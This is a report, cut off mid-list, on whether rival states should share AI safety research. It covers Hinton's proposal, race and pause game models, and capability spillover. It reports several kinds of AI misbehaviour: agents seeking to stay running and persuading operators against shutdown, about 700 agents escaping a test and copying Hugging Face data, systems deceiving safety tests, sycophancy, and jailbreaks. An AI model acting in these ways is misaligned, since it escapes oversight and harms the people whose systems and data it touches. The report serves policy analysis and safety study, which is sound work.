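# Why rival states might share AI safety research

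## The proposal and the argument behind it

Under the proposal, governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and may use it against one another, would share methods for keeping AI systems under human control while keeping secret how their most capable systems work. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since campaigned on the dangers of AI. His argument starts from the premise that states can gain by using AI to attack and deceive each other, but no state gains if AI systems take power from all of them.

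A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can write, program and plan, whereas a narrower system might only read X-rays. Private companies in the United States and China build most frontier models.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Hinton usually speaks of a "takeover", the extreme case. Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In a much smaller incident in July 2026, about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a closed cybersecurity test at OpenAI, broke into the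 servers of the public AI model library Hugging Face, and copied private data, according to OKdiario's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel de Física y padrino de la IA (78 años)* (2026). Those agents acted outside human direction, but people could still shut them down.

Safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, testing them for dangers and keeping them under human control. Hinton guessed at a Geneva conference in April 2026 that it makes up "maybe one percent" of all work on AI, according to the AFP report in Malay Mail, *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026).

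An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its current name. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that a government official confirmed in July 2025 that the institutions had set it up with state support. Several governments' institutes already belong to an intergovernmental network, which the governments announced in Seoul in 2024, but Hinton is proposing something different.

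### Hinton's case

Hinton put the argument to the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in December 2024, and again in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Jin and Qian (2025) reported the speech and an interview with him in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He began by warning that an AI agent with a task will try to stay in operation and gain more control, because both help with almost any task. Its operators cannot count on switching it off, because a system far better than they are at persuasion would talk them out of it. Hinton compared the situation to raising a tiger cub, whose owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it, and said that getting rid of AI is not an option.

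He then sorted the uses of AI by whether countries' interests in them agree. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reported that he thought cooperation unlikely on "cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos for manipulating public opinion". RT is a source to handle with care, but Hinton gave the same list a few months later in an interview with the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao. Her transcript, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), contains the fullest version of the argument. Hinton told her that countries cooperate when their interests are aligned and compete when they are "anti-aligned". A state that breaks into a rival's computers has no reason to help the rival keep it out. But no government wants AI to take over, so Hinton concludes that governments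 will work together to prevent it.

Hinton also included the use of AI to create new viruses among the dangers on which states would cooperate, although that harm comes from people rather than from AI itself. In January 2026 he divided the harms of AI into misuse by bad actors, mass unemployment and takeover by AI itself, as quoted in University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*. Within the misuse category, states' interests are anti-aligned on harms that a state can aim at somebody else and aligned on harms that it cannot aim. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly bases the hope of cooperation on a shared instinct for self-preservation, but the guardrails it describes Washington and Beijing as exploring are mostly about keeping powerful models away from malign actors, which is closer to the virus case than to a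 takeover.

Hinton's proposal is fairly modest. Each country would have a research institute on its own soil, where researchers with access to the country's most capable AI would test ways of training it not to seek control over people. They would share their techniques and results with the other institutes without revealing how their country's best system works. The other institutes could then try the techniques on their own systems. Hinton told Zhao that countries will not help each other make AI smarter, because each wants the smartest AI. But he considers the problem of making AI not want control "more or less independent" of that one. He told Jin and Qian that any country that found a good method "would be very happy to share it". Hinton calls this collaboration, but coordination is more exact, since the institutes would pursue an agreed aim separately instead of doing the work jointly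 (cooperation covers both).

The recipient of a training technique need not take much on trust, because it can test the technique at home and drop it if it fails. A rival's promise not to build something, by contrast, requires inspection. But the tests can be misleading. Concordia AI reports that a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton, warned in Shanghai that advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control. A system that hid its aims during tests could make a bad technique look good, and the network would then spread that technique.

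The design also assumes that governments can secure access to frontier models for their institutes, since without it they would have nothing to share. Companies own most of these models, and few governments are in a position to get access to one at all. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. Yet Hinton does not expect the United States to join at the start. He told reporters in Shanghai, according to RT, that "rational" nations should find cooperation relatively easy but that it may be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. He told Zhao more bluntly that he does not expect such collaboration while Donald Trump is in power. He imagines some European countries starting the network, perhaps with Singapore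 and South Korea, with China as a possible partner and the United States joining later. Such a network would at first leave out the country with most of the computing capacity, and therefore many of the systems whose escape its members would have most reason to fear.

Hinton has also described a more ambitious version. In an interview on 9 July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he called US-Chinese work on the problem the "thin end of a wedge" that might make their race a bit less bad. Asked what researchers should work on, he said he wanted an international effort to set up institutes that would train AI to be benevolent. They would also make sure that the most powerful systems are benevolent, so that these could control malevolent systems when people no longer can. The second aim fits poorly with the claim that safety and capability are separate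 problems, because the rivals are competing over whose AI is the most powerful.

In 2026 Hinton turned to more urgent demands. OKdiario reports that on 16 September, after a closed meeting with members of Congress, he told reporters that AI would get out of control unless people acted, that development had to slow down, and that Congress had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place. He also wants developers to prove a model's safety to an independent body before release, as drug makers must, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). In November, after hearing Christiano lecture in Toronto, he said that a takeover might happen within 18 months. He said he would tell a group of government leaders this, and two days later he spoke at a meeting of the European Union's heads of state and government in Dublin.

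Christiano's figures are subjective estimates. La Nouvelle Tribune reports them as 15 percent over three years, given in September, and roughly 50 percent if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Still, if Hinton takes such dates seriously, they bear on his own proposal. New research institutes need time to hire people and more time to produce results, and a danger that could arrive within 18 months leaves little time for either.

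### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that rivals will share safety research follows only if four claims hold, at least roughly:

1. Loss of control would harm every state, including the one whose AI escaped.
2. Governments believe this strongly enough to act on it.
3. Researchers can separate methods for keeping AI safe from methods for making it more capable.
4. A state gains when its rival's AI is safer.

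Hinton treats it as close to self-evident that losing control of AI would harm every country, and for a full takeover it is hard to disagree with him. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him telling the Guardian in the autumn of 2026, "You don't get a second chance". Smaller losses of control might harm some countries more than others. If a system escaped in one country and disabled the banks of another, the two governments would draw different lessons.

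Governments that all oppose an AI takeover could also disagree about what counts as harm, and so want different things from safety research. Hinton believes that people cannot control an AI much smarter than they are, so he wants researchers to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares for her baby. "We're the babies", he told Zhao. GZERO Media (2025), summarising a television interview with him, suggests that a discovery of this kind by American or Chinese scientists might lead to international cooperation. It might, but a ruler could see an AI that nobody can overrule, however kind, as the loss of control he wanted to avoid. Concordia AI reports that China's official account of Hinton's meeting with a vice minister in July 2025 had him saying that AI must remain under human control, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison to a mother and baby.

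A government can oppose an AI takeover without doing anything about it. To spend money and give up secrets, it must also believe the danger is likely enough and near enough. The Hungarian site 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that Hinton told the Guardian an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl might finally bring world leaders, except Trump, to their senses. His examples were a worldwide power cut and a hack that brought down the global payment system for a week. If leaders need a shock of that size, most of them do not yet hold the belief that his argument requires. Hinton also cannot offer them a measurement of the risk. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, but in July 2025 he told his interviewer that all such numbers are "just gut feelings". An official who privately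 guessed one percent could accept every step of Hinton's reasoning and still decide not to fund any of the work.

"More or less independent" is a strong claim about a technical field, and Hinton does not defend it at length. Safety research can also make an AI system more capable, a side effect called capability spillover. Christiano's method, training on human feedback, is an example. It steers a system toward what people want, which is a safety aim, but the same steering also made chatbots into useful products. A government that shared the next such method might give its rival a more capable AI as well as a safer one. Sharing might still be the right choice if the danger were great enough and the gain in capability small, but it would have a disadvantage that Hinton assumes is close to zero.

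The argument depends heavily on the last claim, about the rival's safety, which gets little attention. A country can fear a takeover and still not want to give its rival the means to prevent one. The claim holds if an AI that escaped in the rival's territory would endanger everyone, because making the rival's system safer would then reduce the danger at home too. But an AI that reliably does what its owners intend is also a better weapon for them. A rival with a safety method may also feel free to push ahead faster, taking more risk because the method has made each step less dangerous, an effect known as risk compensation. A government might even withhold a method in the hope that its rival, lacking one, would slow down.

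### Kinds of cooperation

States could cooperate in several ways to prevent loss of control over AI. These differ in what each side shares and how much it must trust the other. The simplest is for a state to publish a method or result that anyone may use. It can do this without an agreement, so the main drawback is that the research may also help others make AI more capable. Publishing is also the closest to what Hinton proposes, although his institutes might share results only with one another.

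Joint testing, in which several institutes run agreed tests on the same AI models and compare the results, requires more. The institutes must agree on a method, and at least one of them must usually let outsiders examine a model from its own country, which risks revealing what the model can do and where it is weak. Warning of incidents involves no research. It requires an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government tells another of a serious AI incident, and a government willing to admit a failure quickly to a rival that might exploit it. Concordia AI notes that the action plan issued by the Shanghai conference in July 2025 lists shared testing platforms and "threat information sharing" as separate items. A government could well adopt one without the other.

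Mutual restraint is a different kind of undertaking, in which each side agrees not to build or release something and loses ground in the race if the other cheats. It therefore depends on verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its commitment, ideally without seeing its secrets. The Korea Times calls for a slowdown first, to allow time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and incident monitoring. Hinton's institutes would not require anyone to slow down, which is a large part of their appeal to states in a race. His September 2026 call for a slowdown is a call for restraint, which a government could refuse while still agreeing to share techniques.

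Hinton mixes these kinds of cooperation in his own comparisons. In Shanghai, by RT's account, he likened his network to Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear non-proliferation, and with Zhao he pointed to American and Russian work on the space station. The space station is full collaboration, with both countries' crews and hardware in one place. Non-proliferation kept weapons from third countries but did not oblige either superpower to share its own scientists' discoveries with the other.

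## Formal models of when sharing with a rival pays

A state that gives its rival a safety method protects itself in case the rival wins the race, but may also make that win more likely. Whether the state gains on balance depends on which effect is larger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to compare them. Most game-theoretic work on the AI race studies how many precautions competing states will take, or when they would agree to pause, rather than whether they should share safety research. Still, these models include nearly all the quantities that a decision to share depends on, and one of them needs only a small extension to cover sharing.

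### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the basic model used in this literature. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and if the AI does not work as intended, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everybody. A losing team values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

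Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. The gain is this extra chance multiplied by the safety level and the enmity, because the team's own win replaces a rival's. The loss comes from a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with *n* teams is one case in *n*. The gain and loss balance when the safety level equals µ divided by the product of *n* and the enmity. If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity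 is 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to lower enmity, alongside building trust and merging projects. They do not derive this effect. The idea that sharing discoveries makes states less hostile is a guess about politics, and the model shows only how much lower hostility would help.

A less expected result of the model is that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows anybody's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows everyone's. A team that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This matters for a network of research institutes, because a safety result can reveal something about the system that produced it.

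Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that openness can also make a race safer. They let luck play a part instead of assuming that the highest score always wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk in a highly decisive race between hostile states, as in the earlier model, but lowers it in a less decisive race, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

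In this model, states share knowledge of how capable each side is, not safety methods. The model has a limited but practical implication for Hinton's network, whose institutes would keep the workings of their best systems secret. That secrecy is prudent if the race is close and decisive, but if the race is less decisive, it could add to the danger by letting each side overestimate the other.

### Pausing, and the cost of losing control

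In the model of Armstrong and colleagues a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Hinton's argument needs it to be much worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed the limit. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and it asks when two states would pause the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the steps from assumptions to result deserve some care. The model has five quantities:

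- The capability gap is the leader's head start. With no gap, both states have even odds if they act alike.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 it gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states if the winner's AI escapes control. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* can be larger than that.
- The safety level, *s*, is the probability that the winner's AI stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
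- Uncertainty measures how loosely capability translates into victory. The higher it is, the less a sprint improves a state's odds.

Let *p* be a state's chance of winning, *s* its own safety level and *r* its rival's. Its expected value is then

*p* × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*r* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*) × *C*]

The second half of the formula shows why helping a rival can be in a state's own interest. If the rival wins, what happens to the state depends on the rival's safety level.

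If two equally capable states both pause, with *W* = 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, each has even odds of winning and an expected value of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, but 15 percent of its victories end in catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the pause is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls to 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. When *C* is higher, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

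A state whose rival is already racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing would cut its chance of winning to about 18 percent, and the rival would probably win with an unsafe system anyway. On these assumptions, pausing is better than racing only if *C* is above about 8.86.

The two thresholds separate three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. Below 1.59, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

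Their fourth situation, Subversion, requires a capability gap. If the leader's head start gives it an 88 percent chance of winning on equal terms, and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard still races, because sprinting while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to about 38 percent.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. At parity, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces them to about 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that doubts whether a sprint would win has less reason to take the risk.

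### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Writers on the AI race disagree about which of two games it resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, a mutual pause is the best outcome for both, and each side races only because it fears the other will.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. In the version they attribute to advocates of racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, though only the order of these numbers matters. They object that this order understates the dangers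 of a race, which the winner also faces, and that the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence what its opponent does.

Roussel and colleagues credit the trust dilemma reading to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), among others. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that a race raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. They say a 2026 report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, combines the two readings in one model. The model includes what states earn from AI before AGI arrives, as well as their beliefs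 about the costs and about how soon AGI will arrive.

The payoff formula above can also produce either game. The table shows the payoffs it gives one of two equal states when *W* = 1 and uncertainty is 0.1.

| Cost of lost control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.275 | 0.060 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *C* = 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.125 | −0.063 | Trust dilemma |
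| *C* = 10 | 0.500 | −0.531 | −1.075 | −1.044 | Pausing is best regardless |

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how bad loss of control would be compared with coming second. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) criticize scholars of international relations for focusing on narrow AI. Being overtaken by a rival and being drawn into war are familiar from past arms races, they argue, but losing control of AI is a new danger, and an analysis that ignores it is badly incomplete. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That could decide the American choice if the race is a trust dilemma, but would make no difference if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

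### From pausing to sharing

None of these papers works out whether a state should give its rival a safety method. The formula from Roussel and colleagues can be extended to give a rough answer, but the extension below is this report's illustration, not their result.

Suppose that two equal states are both racing, with *W* = 1 and *C* = 2. Each has even odds and a safety level of 0.85, and so an expected value of 0.125. One of them now gives the other a method that raises the other's safety level by 0.05, to 0.90. Since the method may also make the rival's AI more capable, let it raise the rival's chance of winning by *e*. The sharer's expected value becomes

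(0.5 − *e*) × 0.55 − (0.5 + *e*) × 0.20 = 0.175 − 0.75*e*

If the method adds nothing to the rival's capability, sharing raises the sharer's value from 0.125 to 0.175. Sharing still leaves the sharer better off as long as *e* is below about 0.067, so the rival's chance of winning can rise from 50 percent to almost 57 percent.

The sharer gains only when the rival wins. It has lost the race, but its risk of also suffering a catastrophe has fallen from 15 to 10 percent. Sharing requires no goodwill, because at *W* = 1 the sharer gets nothing from a rival's safe victory and helps only to protect itself. This is a numerical version of Hinton's argument, and his contrast with offensive uses of AI also holds. Sharing a tool for breaking into computers raises *e* without changing the rival's safety level, so the sharer's value becomes 0.125 − 0.85*e*, which is a loss for any *e* above zero.

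How much capability a state can give away and still gain from sharing depends on its estimate of *C*. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on *e* is about 3 percentage points at *C* = 1 and about 21 at *C* = 5. At *C* = 10, the state would gain from sharing even if it guaranteed the rival's victory. A government that puts *C* near zero gains almost nothing by sharing, so the case for sharing depends on what governments believe about the danger.

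Who is ahead also matters, because a state benefits from its rival's safety only if the rival wins. A leader that expects to win therefore has little to gain from sharing. With an 88 percent chance of victory and *C* = 2, the leader can tolerate its rival's chances rising by only about 1.6 percentage points, whereas a laggard with a 12 percent chance can tolerate a rise of almost 12 points. Yet the leader probably has the most useful methods to share. If the United States leads, it might hesitate to join Hinton's network no matter who is president.

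If each state gives the other a method that adds 0.05 to the recipient's safety, and any gains in capability cancel out, each state's expected value doubles to 0.25. When *e* is below 0.05, each state does best by sharing, whatever the other does. When *e* is above 0.067, the exchange is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would still be better off if both shared, but each would rather receive the other's method and keep its own. A network would then need rules that make what a member receives depend on what it gives.

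The example gives some reason to doubt that sharing would also help states trust each other enough to pause. Both states in it are racing and neither plans to stop, yet each still gains by sharing when *e* is small. A state that receives a safety method from its rival therefore learns little about whether the rival intends to slow down.

### If the rival uses safety to race harder

The calculation so far assumes that the rival keeps all its other precautions. This is the calculation's weakest assumption, since risk compensation could lead the rival to relax them.

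In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that gives up precautions gains speed at a fixed rate. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the rival uses the new method to keep its overall risk at 15 percent while moving as fast as a state that accepts a 20 percent risk. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 62 percent, and the sharer's expected value falls from 0.125 to about 0.02, even if the method itself adds nothing to the rival's capability. In this example, sharing stops paying once the rival converts about a third of its safety gain into speed.

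*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a different model to examine whether a rival would behave this way. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. One state can be ahead of the other in knowledge, and a disaster is always worse for each state than losing.

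The paper then examines what happens when the most powerful version becomes safer for both states, as it would if one of them published a method. Each deployment carries less risk, but a state that had been holding back may now find the risk acceptable and deploy, which puts pressure on the other to do the same. In one example, with fairly low enmity (0.3) and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above about 20 percent, the leader can too, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore move both states from caution to always deploying their most powerful version, and the race as a whole would become more likely to end in disaster.

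The public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the result to cases in which competitors "are not deploying the riskiest technologies". The proof covers two evenly matched states and requires a weaker version of the technology that performs moderately well and is quite safe, since otherwise holding back would not be attractive. For a race with a leader and a laggard, Stafford and colleagues used numerical calculations and found the same pattern over a wide range of values. When there are several equilibria, they consider only the safest, so real states could behave less cautiously than the model predicts.

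Once states are already deploying the most powerful systems they can build, further safety advances cannot make them less restrained, so the advances reduce the risk. States reach this point sooner when enmity is high. The objection is therefore weaker for bitter rivals racing at full speed than for moderately hostile states that are still limiting what they deploy. This supports Hinton's proposal, which is meant for bitter rivals. The argument is less reassuring if a laboratory is withholding a system because it cannot yet control it, since a partial solution might persuade the laboratory to release the system without making it safe enough.

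Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back small safety advances until the work has progressed far enough to reduce the risk substantially, though they do not conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. They also suggest that researchers could work on the safety of a less powerful version of a technology, so that states have a reason to choose it. Their advice concerns weapons technologies and aims to lower the total risk of disaster, not to maximise the sharer's own payoff. Waiting is poorly suited to a danger that may be near.

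They also found that a gain in capability can lower the shared risk. A hostile laggard that still has a fair chance of winning is dangerous because cutting corners is its best hope. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, and the shared risk falls. A method that helped such a laggard would hurt the sharer's chances of winning but might make the race safer. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up raises the risk instead, because a laggard that had been content to wait begins to compete seriously.

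### Sharing in return for restraint

A state could attach a condition to what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard, in return, stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty that obliges them not to build nuclear weapons.

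Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work, because once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the reward for winning is high, the bargain is possible only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Neither side needs perfect monitoring.

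Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety. The leader in their model gives away general technical progress, so in that respect the bargain is nearly the opposite of Hinton's plan. The two could be combined, but a leader would be less willing to share both safety methods and capability than safety methods alone.

### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can shut others out. A world in which no AI escapes human control fits this definition well. A method for keeping AI under control fits only in part, because any number of states can use it at once but a state that discovers it can keep it secret. Secrecy is wasteful here because copying a method takes far fewer resources than finding it.

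Rival states may each leave the other to pay for research that would benefit both. Suppose a research programme costs 3 and would be worth 2 to each of two states. The total benefit of 4 exceeds the cost, but neither state would pay for the programme alone, so if each tries to free-ride, nobody does the research. Adding more states increases the total benefit without giving any single government a stronger reason to pay.

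Emery-Xu and colleagues derive a related effect in their race model. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions determine the risk. An extension makes the loser's precautions count too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' precautions count equally, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted. The exception is where safety requires so little sacrifice that both states choose full safety.

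Air pollution is a parallel case. Since 1985, states have reduced sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions. The economist Todd Sandler argues that this is because a state keeps much more of the benefit from cutting sulphur than it would from cutting nitrogen oxides.

The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues concerns precautions rather than publishing methods, but similar reasoning applies to research. A state that expects free access to its rival's methods has less reason to fund its own work, so free-riding could leave a network that shared everything with less to share. However, a state still has some reason to fund its own research, which also protects it from its own AI whatever other states do. Sharing also spares the institutes from making the same discovery twice, so the same budget produces more research.

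The usual remedy for free-riding is to exclude those who do not contribute, but this works less well for safety methods. In the worked example, a state gains by sharing a safety method that adds little to capability, even with a rival that offers nothing in return, because a rival without the method endangers everyone. The rival knows this, so it has little reason to take a threat of exclusion seriously. A network could instead ask its members to commit money or researchers before anyone knows who will make the discoveries.

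### What the models leave out

The numbers in these models are assumptions, and some of the results depend heavily on them. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent risk of a race from surveys of AI researchers, who were guessing about systems that do not exist. The researchers' opinions varied widely, and Roussel and colleagues, who had to choose one figure, acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. No survey can determine the value of *C*, because it compares a possible end of civilisation with the benefits of geopolitical supremacy.

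Several simplifications bias the results in a known direction. For example, Roussel and colleagues stop the race when one state wins, so only the winner's AI can escape. In reality, the loser might keep building, and its AI could cause a catastrophe even after the sharer had won. The sharer would then benefit from the rival's safety whether it won or lost, which would strengthen the argument for sharing, particularly for a leader.

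The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally makes sharing look more worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by citing the fear of some Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have harmed every country equally. But a smaller accident in the rival's territory might harm only the rival. The sharer's gain in the worked example would then disappear, and a hostile government might even welcome the accident.

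States may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The sharer decides whether to share based on its own estimate of *C*, but the recipient decides whether to use the method, and a government that sees little danger may reject a method that slows it even slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival is less worried about disaster, because it would lose too much by being much slower than the rival.

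Treating each state as a single player also ignores the fact that a government may first have to obtain a method from a private company, whose competitors would benefit if it were shared. Roussel and colleagues point to a similar problem within governments, where a party facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. Their model also has only two states that make one decision each. With repeated decisions, a state could share one method and see how its rival used it before deciding whether to share the next, which would limit the damage from risk compensation.

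Above all, no model can supply *e*, the amount by which a safety method improves a rival's chance of winning. Governments would struggle even to estimate it because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. In the worked example, a method would be well worth sharing if it added one percentage point to the rival's chances, but not if it added ten. Governments could tell which case they faced only from the technical content of the research.

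## Which safety research can be shared without strengthening a rival

Some safety methods would help a rival more than others. Training chatbots on people's ratings made them more useful as well as better behaved, but a device that certifies how much computing power a data centre has used does not help anyone build a better model. Hinton's claim that control and capability are nearly independent problems may therefore be true of only some safety research.

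### How safety methods make AI more capable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives an early account of capability spillover, which it calls "capabilities externalities". Some changes make a model safer without affecting its general abilities, while others improve both. Gains in safety and capability are easy to confuse in work on truthfulness, because a model that gives more correct answers misleads its users less but is also more capable. The paper recommends working on narrower aims, such as calibration (the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right), which can improve without the model getting more answers right.

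*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models on benchmarks (standard tests) of safety and of general capability to measure how much the two overlap. On many of the safety benchmarks, the more capable models scored higher. This does not prove that safety methods make models more capable, since larger models with more training may also do better on safety tests. But it does mean that a better safety score can reflect a gain in general capability.

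A government that relied on such a score to decide whether to share a method could give away more than it intended. As a precaution, it could test the general capability of a domestic model before and after applying the method. The results would show how much the method improves that model, but not how much it improves a rival's chance of winning, which also depends on how the rival uses it.

Training from human feedback makes a chatbot safer and more useful at the same time. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. People like answers that are harmless and answers that are helpful, so the chatbot learns both qualities from the same comparisons. It learns few new facts but gets better at following instructions.

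Human feedback made AI systems safer, but only partly. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a joint list of research priorities by researchers and officials from 11 countries, notes that training a chatbot to win users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions. Users can also still bypass the safeguards of modern systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to do this. In the worked example of two equal racing states, a method that cut the rival's risk by 5 percentage points was worth sharing only if it added less than about 7 points to the rival's chance of winning. Human feedback could easily have failed that test if one state had invented it in secret.

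Human feedback also stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. One approach has two capable systems argue against each other, and another has weaker but more trustworthy systems watch stronger ones. This research addresses Hinton's worry about AI much smarter than people more directly than most safety research does. But a developer who can reliably grade work that no person could check can also train a model to do that work better. When the Singapore meeting reconvened in May 2026, participants warned that these methods could help developers build AI beyond what people can reliably monitor.

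Other safety methods reduce a model's capabilities. Machine unlearning suppresses what a model knows about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, but it also removes some of the model's legitimate uses in that subject. A rival that received such a method would gain nothing in the race, but it would also have less reason to adopt it than a method that made its models more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, spread without a treaty because it made chatbots better products.

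### Four risks of research with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) put the question in their title, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The 22 authors include computer scientists and specialists in international relations, none of them at a Chinese institution. They chose four areas of research in which international cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates, and rated each area for four risks:

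- Cooperation may advance AI capabilities everywhere, because safety and capability improve together or because a safety method makes a system fit to release.
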